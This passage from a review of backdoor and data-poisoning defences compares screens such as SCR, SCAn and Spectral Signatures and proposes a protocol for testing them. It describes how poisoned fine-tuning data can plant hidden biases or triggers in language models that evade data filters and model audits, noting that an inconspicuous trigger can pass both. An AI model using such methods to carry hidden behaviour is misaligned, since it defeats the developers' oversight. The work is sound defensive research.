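| Classifier trained on the poison | 56% | 36% | 34% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 36% | 56% | 57% |
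| Spectral Signatures | 78% | 36% | 72% | 65% |
| Activation Clustering | 64% | 30% | 56% | 49% |

The filters based on word frequencies and on a language model's judgement flagged less than 6% of the poisoned samples, about the same share as in clean data. The same two kinds of filter did catch every poisoned sample in a conventional attack with a conspicuous trigger word. Draganov and colleagues call the effect of rewriting marginal, but in this model it cut the rate by half or more for three of the four targets. The rate for those three was still well above that of a clean model, and for the fourth, the United Kingdom, it rose.

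The experimental setup makes the failure of the image screens less surprising. By default, every sample in these datasets is poisoned, so there is no clean group to separate the poison from. The researchers also took the features from a general-purpose text model, whereas the original screens take them from a network trained on the suspect data.

The attack also requires much more control over the data than the pretraining attacks. Its strength depended on the proportion of poisoned samples rather than their number, since 2,000 poisoned samples among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. In the version with a trigger, half of the 50,000 samples were poisoned. The danger therefore comes from a supplier who provides a whole dataset, and knowing who produced the data may protect a developer better than inspecting it.

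The successful attack leaves a trace in the data, since the model learns from it and the classifier trained on the poison could sort samples into five groups with about 30% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. But the trace seems to be spread so thinly over thousands of harmless answers that judging them one by one is nearly useless.

### Examining the trained model as well

Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers should supplement data screening with an examination of the trained model. Their experiments support this for the version without a trigger. When they questioned the poisoned models directly about their preferences, a judge noticed something odd in 100% of the evaluations, compared with 30% for a clean model. But Petri, an automated tool that questions a model over several turns, hardly distinguished poisoned models from clean ones.

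Direct questioning worked much less well for models with a trigger, because an auditor who doesn't know the trigger mostly sees the model's normal behaviour. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found no trigger-search tool that reliably exposed every backdoor in a collection of about 800 poisoned language models. A defender who still has the training data could at least take candidate triggers from it and try them on the model. This would be easier if the trigger were an unusual string than if it were a topic or a style of writing.

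Auditing a model and filtering its training data therefore complement each other best when the attack least resembles a backdoor. An audit can expose a general bias that isn't visible in any sample, and a filter can remove a conspicuous trigger that an auditor would never guess. An attack with an inconspicuous trigger and no repeated output could pass both checks.

Hu and colleagues also recommend checking each of an agent's commands before it runs, restricting what the agent may do and asking a person to approve risky operations. Checking commands doesn't require finding the trigger or the poisoned documents, because the attack can do damage only through the command. The check works only for behaviour that is recognisably harmful when it happens, so it would stop an agent from downloading a stranger's program but not a chatbot from praising Ronald Reagan.

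## How screens are evaluated

To test a screen, researchers usually poison a dataset themselves and run the screen on it. Because they know which samples they altered, they can measure things a defender cannot. On unpoisoned datasets, a full test measures how often the screen raises a false alarm and how much clean data it removes. On poisoned datasets, it measures whether the screen detects the attack and identifies the right target class, along with the screen's true and false positive rates. Finally, researchers retrain a model on the remaining data and measure the attack success rate and the clean accuracy, overall and in the target class.

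Leaving out any of these measures can hide a failure. The self-supervised filter described earlier removed nearly all the poisoned images in one attack, yet the trigger usually still worked after retraining. In a recent test on Tiny ImageNet, AGPD flagged 98% of the poisoned images but also 36% of the clean ones.

### A false positive rate needs a denominator

Papers differ in whether they divide the number of false positives by all clean samples or only by those of the target class. SCR's false positive rate averaged 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and rose to 47% when its developers, Yang and colleagues, switched off the step that picks out suspicious classes. Their denominator must include the clean images of other classes. SCR inspects the target class with or without that step, so a rate based only on that class would have stayed about the same.

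With 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, about 49,500 images are clean, and 2% of them is about 970. SCR removes images only from classes it flags as suspicious. If it flagged only the target class, all 970 came from that class's roughly 5,000 clean images, or almost a fifth. For classes of equal size, multiplying the false positive rate by the number of classes gives about the same result.

| Dataset | Classes | SCR's average false positive rate | Clean images lost in the target class, if no other class is suspicious |
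|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 2.0% | about 20% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.43% | about 43% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 0.23% | about 46% |

The dataset with the lowest false positive rate may therefore have lost the largest share of its target class. The rate for an individual attack can also be higher than the average. For TaCT on CIFAR-10, it was 5.9%, which would be more than half of the clean images in the target class if all the false positives were in that class.

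### How often is an alarm right?

Pichler and colleagues complain that almost all defence papers test only backdoored models, whereas they think a model in practice is likely to be clean. Most datasets are presumably clean too, so even a low false alarm rate would produce many false alarms.

Suppose one dataset in 100 is poisoned, and a screen detects 95% of the poisoned sets and raises a false alarm on 5% of the clean ones. Among 10,000 datasets, 100 are poisoned, and the screen detects 95 of them. It also raises an alarm on 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are right. In general, if p is the share of datasets that are poisoned, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate,

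share of alarms that are right = dp / (dp + f(1 − p))

If one dataset in ten were poisoned, 68% of the alarms would be correct, compared with fewer than 2% if one in 1,000 were poisoned. For half of the alarms to be correct when one dataset in 100 is poisoned, the false alarm rate has to be just under 1%. The absence of an alarm is more informative. In the example, only five of the 9,410 datasets that raise no alarm are poisoned.

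Few experiments can establish a false alarm rate as low as 1%. SCR raised no alarm on clean datasets, but it was tested on only three. If a screen's true false alarm rate is f, the probability that it raises no alarm on n independent clean datasets is (1 − f)ⁿ. For three datasets, this probability is below 5% only if f exceeds 63%, so at 95% confidence the test only rules out false alarm rates above 63%.

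| Independent clean datasets, no alarms | Highest false alarm rate still compatible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Training many networks on one clean dataset is no substitute for testing on many clean datasets. The 2020 test of trigger reconstruction used twelve clean networks but only one clean dataset. In their 2025 study of detectors for finished models, Yang and colleagues trained ten clean networks per dataset and ran every detector five times on each. Such repetitions show how much the result depends on chance in training or in the detector, but they can't show how the screen would perform on a dataset with different rare subgroups, near-identical photographs or uneven classes.

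The thousand classes of ImageNet could supply a hundred more clean datasets of ten classes each, with no image in common, although all of them would reflect the same collection practices. If training on each set took half an hour, about as long as CIFAR-10 takes, testing a screen on 59 sets would take roughly 30 hours on one processor.

A detection rate is harder to interpret than a false positive rate. The clean datasets in a test can roughly represent those a defender will meet, but the attacks are not a random sample of future attacks. A screen that detects 19 of 20 published attacks has a 95% detection rate only for those attacks, and an attacker who has read the paper will choose the one it missed.

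### Nine screens on the same attacks

In November 2026, Yang and colleagues compared SCR with eight other screens. They used twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 but only nine on each of the other two datasets, because three clean-label attacks did not reach the required success rate of 80% there. Most poisoning rates were 1% or 5%, lower than in many of the original papers. The table shows the average share of poisoned samples each screen found over ten runs per attack, and the number of attacks in which it found less than 80%, which the researchers regard as a failure. SAM-Beatrix is Beatrix with the sharpness-aware training described earlier.

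| Screen | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | Failures in 30 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0 |
| Confusion Training | 80.3% | 62.0% | 87.0% | 7 |
| SPECTRE | 86.0% | 65.6% | 66.1% | 11 |
| AGPD | 71.2% | 43.3% | 63.9% | 12 |
| PSBD | 74.1% | 54.8% | 53.0% | 12 |
| SCAn | 40.0% | 65.9% | 65.7% | 13 |
| SAM-Beatrix | 83.2% | 68.8% | 77.8% | 14 |
| Beatrix | 81.2% | 37.4% | 53.7% | 16 |
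| FLARE | 41.3% | 52.7% | 33.3% | 17 |

Each of the eight older screens failed on at least one attack in every dataset. The averages don't show how severe many of these failures were. Confusion Training found more than 80% of the poisoned samples in ten of the twelve attacks on CIFAR-10 and none in the other two. An attacker can choose the attack, so the worst result matters more to a defender than the average.

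All 13 of SCAn's failures occurred because it did not identify the poisoned class. In the other 17 tests, it found at least 90% of the poisoned samples and flagged almost no clean ones. Its reported average false positive rate is 0.00%, but this leaves out any clean images that SCAn would have removed from a wrongly chosen class. The researchers gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples, so its 11 failures must come from how it scores the samples.

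FLARE did very well in its developers' tests, with 10% of CIFAR-10 poisoned. Here, with 1% poisoned, it found 7% of the BadNets images. Against an attack that hides a different faint pattern in every image, it found 0.9% of the poisoned images and flagged half of the clean ones, apparently because it removed the wrong one of its two clusters.

Judging AGPD only by its true positive rate makes it look better than it was. In four of its six successes on Tiny ImageNet, it also flagged 33% to 37% of all clean images, more than 30,000 each time.

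SCR performed best by a wide margin, but it is the researchers' own method, and they chose the attacks, the poisoning rates and SCR's settings. They gave every screen that needs clean samples 30 per class, or 300 in total for CIFAR-10, while Confusion Training used 2,000 in its main experiments. All the attacks had a single target class, as SCR assumes when it compares classes. The table covers only poisoned datasets, so it can't be used to compare false alarm rates.

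A method's results can depend heavily on which attacks are tested. Confusion Training found at least 90% of the poisoned samples in all four clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10. Lin and colleagues, who developed RPP, tested a different clean-label attack, Narcissus, and Confusion Training found 22% of the poisoned samples. Activation Clustering found 9%, Spectral Signatures 12%, trigger reconstruction 14% and Anti-Backdoor Learning 2%. *ASSET*, which is missing from the SCR comparison, found 92%. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, too, the researchers' own method had the highest average.

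A screen's results can differ widely between papers, even for the same attack and dataset. Against Adap-Blend on CIFAR-10, Confusion Training found 87% of the poisoned samples in the tests by Lin and colleagues and none in the SCR comparison. Differences in poisoning rates, trusted samples or training could each explain this.

### Counting labels as a control

A screen may identify the right target class using no more information than the label counts. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), which introduces a detector for finished models, gives this as the reason its tests leave out screens that need the training data. If an attacker relabels a fifth of a ten-class dataset into one class, that class makes up about 28% of the data (the 20% that are poisoned, plus a tenth of the remaining 80%). Counting the labels is then enough to identify the target class, and according to the paper, Spectral Signatures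 and Activation Clustering do no better than such a count.

Counting labels can reveal the target class in common benchmarks such as CIFAR-10, which has exactly 5,000 training images in every class. Relabelling even 50 images into one class makes it the largest. In the SCR comparison, a count would presumably have found the target of the BadNets attack with 1% poisoning, which SCAn did not find. Classes in real datasets usually differ in size, so a large class is not evidence of an attack. A test of target-class inference therefore needs datasets with uneven classes, or at least a comparison with a simple count. Counting doesn't reveal the target of clean-label attacks, because they leave the number of images per class unchanged.

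### What would removing other images have done?

A low attack success rate after cleansing doesn't prove that the screen found the right images, because removing enough images at random can also weaken an attack. Yang and colleagues therefore retrained networks on four versions of each dataset. SCR cleansed the first. The second, the random control, is missing as many images from each class as SCR removed, but chosen at random. The third, the perfect control, is missing exactly the poisoned images. The fourth was never poisoned. Each cell in the table gives the average attack success rate, then the clean accuracy in the target class.

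| Training data | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal | 93.6% / 92.6% | 66.5% / 74.8% | 59.6% / 67.6% |
| SCR | 0.5% / 93.0% | 0.1% / 86.3% | 0.1% / 85.8% |
| Perfect removal | 1.1% / 95.3% | 0.2% / 89.9% | 1.1% / 88.2% |
| Never poisoned | – / 92.8% | – / 87.0% | – / 82.0% |

Random removal hardly affected the attacks on CIFAR-10 but weakened them on the other two datasets, where classes are small. In one CIFAR-100 attack, the target class had about 500 clean and 500 poisoned images. SCR removed all the poisoned images and, if it flagged no other class, about 300 of the clean ones. Removing 800 of the 1,000 at random would leave only about 100 poisoned images. The random control shows how much of the drop in the attack's success rate comes simply from deleting most of the class.

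The perfect control shows the best that cleansing could achieve. Compared with it, SCR's accuracy in the target class was 2.3 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10, 3.6 on CIFAR-100 and 2.4 on Tiny ImageNet, which suggests that removing clean images did some harm. SCR's overall accuracy was within 0.3 points of the control on every dataset, but a loss in one class barely changes overall accuracy when there are many classes. A loss of 3.6 points in one class out of 100 changes the average by less than 0.04 points.

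These differences are uncertain because they are based on few test images. Tiny ImageNet has only 50 per class, so one image changes a class's accuracy by two percentage points. Chance may also explain why, on all three datasets, the networks trained on never-poisoned data did worse in the target class than those trained after perfect removal of the poisoned samples.

SCR also left a lower attack success rate than perfect removal did, but this doesn't mean that it cleaned the data better. Even a network without a backdoor assigns a few triggered images to the target class by mistake. SCR removed many clean images of that class, so the network probably predicts it less often, with or without a trigger.

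### What the literature tests

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences, nearly all from nine leading AI and computer security conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 60% of the defences work on finished models, and a third act during training. Few act only on the data before training, so the review reflects practice across the whole field more than in screening research.

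About 73% of the defences were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used full ImageNet. The most common attacks were BadNets and the blended-image attack, both from 2017. Clean-label attacks were rare, and most triggers were visible. Only nine papers measured how well the attack was hidden. About 58% of papers considered an adaptive attacker (67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences).

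Most papers also didn't discuss what the defence does when there is no attack, which supports the complaint by Pichler and colleagues, though such discussion has become more common over the years. Papers reported clean accuracy less often than the attack success rate, with about 48% of those at AI conferences and 39% at security conferences including it. Only about 5% reported how long the defence takes to run.

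Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with about fifteen defences, five attacks, four network designs and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). The successful runs took more than 170 days of computing time. Poisoning rates ranged from 0% to 20%.

Results varied greatly between datasets. META-SIFT, which selects a clean subset of the data, kept the attack success rate on ImageNet below 2% on average, while accuracy stayed at about 71%. On CIFAR-100, accuracy was between 9% and 13%, even without an attack. Most researchers test on an easier dataset first, which would have given the wrong idea of how META-SIFT performs on ImageNet.

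Spectral Signatures did badly on CIFAR-100. The attacks still succeeded 95% of the time on average when a fifth of the data was poisoned. Accuracy on unpoisoned data was 69%, compared with about 80% for the same network designs without a defence.

A low attack success rate does not always mean that a defence worked. On ImageNet, I-BAU, a method for repairing backdoored models, reduced the average success rate to below 5%, but the repaired models classified only 1% to 2% of ordinary images correctly, so they had lost almost everything they had learned, including the response to the trigger. Other attacks fail even without a defence. Narcissus succeeded at most 1.7% of the time on undefended ImageNet models, so a low rate after a defence would not show that the defence worked.

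Repeating an experiment can also change its result. Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100, with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the attack success rate fluctuated strongly for more than half. A paper that reports only one run could therefore show the same defence succeeding or failing.

Three of the defences, including one that clusters the training data, did not always finish within ten hours. Several runs on ImageNet failed because they needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory.

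These experiments used the default settings from each defence's published code. A defender facing an unknown attack may have no better settings to use, but the researchers acknowledge that tuning would probably have improved some results. Their figures therefore measure how the defences perform on a new dataset without tuning, not their best possible performance.

### A test outside images

*Weaponizing Ground Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) tested six defences on data for malware detectors, which classify program files as harmful or harmless. Developers often take the labels for these files from antivirus software. The attackers changed a few bytes in a file so that the antivirus software gave it the wrong label, then added many slightly different copies to the training data. They wanted the detector to misclassify 60 particular files, half of them malware, in their original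 form, so there was no trigger.

The dataset contained about 241,000 Windows files, and the test covered eight malware detectors with very different designs. Poisoned files made up 3.7% of the training data. The defences included Spectral Signatures, Beatrix, SCAn and a loss-based filter. With labels from a single antivirus product, the attack succeeded for 97.9% of the target files without a defence and for 88.5% to 93.1% with one, averaged over the detectors. With combined labels from 13 products, the defences reduced the success rate from 92.1% to between 82.1% and 86.7%.

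Every method except one, a defence that combines several models, removed the 5% of files in each class that it ranked most suspicious. That was more files than had been poisoned, so a method that ranked them well could have removed every poisoned file. The poisoned files resembled ordinary ones in the detectors' features, which probably explains the poor rankings.

The test is weak evidence of how these screens would handle a backdoor in malware data, because without a trigger the poisoned files had no shared pattern to find. Removing a fixed 5% also means that SCAn can't classify a dataset as clean, and the researchers give no false alarm rate. But a defender who doesn't know the attack can't be sure that it involves a trigger, and screens designed for backdoors offered little protection against this triggerless attack, apart from a few combinations of defence and detector.

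### Help that a defender would not have

Many experiments give a screen information that is unavailable in practice, such as the target class, the true amount of poison, and the best setting as measured with the attacker's trigger.

Choosing a screen's threshold on the test data also helps it, though less obviously. In the 2020 test of trigger reconstruction, two rival screens had this help and still performed worse than the paper's own method, which strengthens the paper's conclusion. A paper that tuned its own method this way would have weaker evidence, because a threshold chosen on the test data can work very well there and fail on another dataset.

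Such help is legitimate if the aim is to examine one step of a screen. Giving a screen the target class, for example, tests only how well it finds poisoned samples once that class is known, and the paper should say so. For a test of the whole screen, Abad and colleagues recommend either using default settings for all methods or putting the same effort into tuning each. It would be stricter to choose all settings on one group of datasets and attacks, fix them, and report results only for others.

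Researchers can also make a screen look more effective by poisoning more data than an attacker needs to. Yang and colleagues compared published results for methods that inspect trained models with their own results at lower poisoning rates. UNICORN, which reconstructs triggers, had detected 95% of BadNets models at a poisoning rate of 5%, but it detected 54% at 0.1%. For BTI-DBF, a similar method, the figure fell from 100% to 72%. They also found that attacks were harder to detect when they used only one or a few source classes than when they used every class except the target.

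### A minimum protocol

The failures above suggest what a test of a screen should include at the least.

1. Run the complete screen with fixed settings, and don't tell it the target class, the poisoning rate or whether the data is poisoned. SCAn was accurate once it had the right class, but it missed the class in 13 of 30 tests.
2. Include at least 59 different unpoisoned datasets, some with uneven classes or natural subgroups, and report both the alarms and the samples removed. Three datasets without an alarm are compatible with a false alarm rate of 63%, and GradSentry removed far more from one clean text dataset than from three others.
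3. Show that each attack works without a defence, and include the lowest poisoning rate at which it does. Narcissus had no effect on ImageNet to begin with, and UNICORN's detection rate fell by 41 points when the poisoning rate fell from 5% to 0.1%.
4. Compare target-class inference with a simple count of the labels. On a balanced dataset, the count alone exposes a dirty-label attack.
5. Give the number of poisoned and clean samples removed from each class. SCR's false positive rate of 2% may mean that a fifth of the target class is gone.
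6. Report every attack separately, including several clean-label attacks and at least one with many target classes. Confusion Training did well in four clean-label attacks and badly in a fifth, and SCAn found nothing when half of the classes were targets.
7. Retrain on the cleansed data, next to the random and perfect controls, and report accuracy in the target class as well as overall. A loss of 3.6 points in one class of CIFAR-100 was invisible in the overall accuracy.
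8. Use several datasets and network designs, and repeat each run. META-SIFT was among the worst defences for accuracy on CIFAR-100 and the best on ImageNet, and many attack success rates changed from one run to the next.
9. Design an attack against the screen itself. Activation Clustering worked against ordinary attacks on traffic signs but failed against TaCT, which exploits its main assumption.
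10. Report the running time and memory on a large dataset, because some defences did not finish within ten hours.
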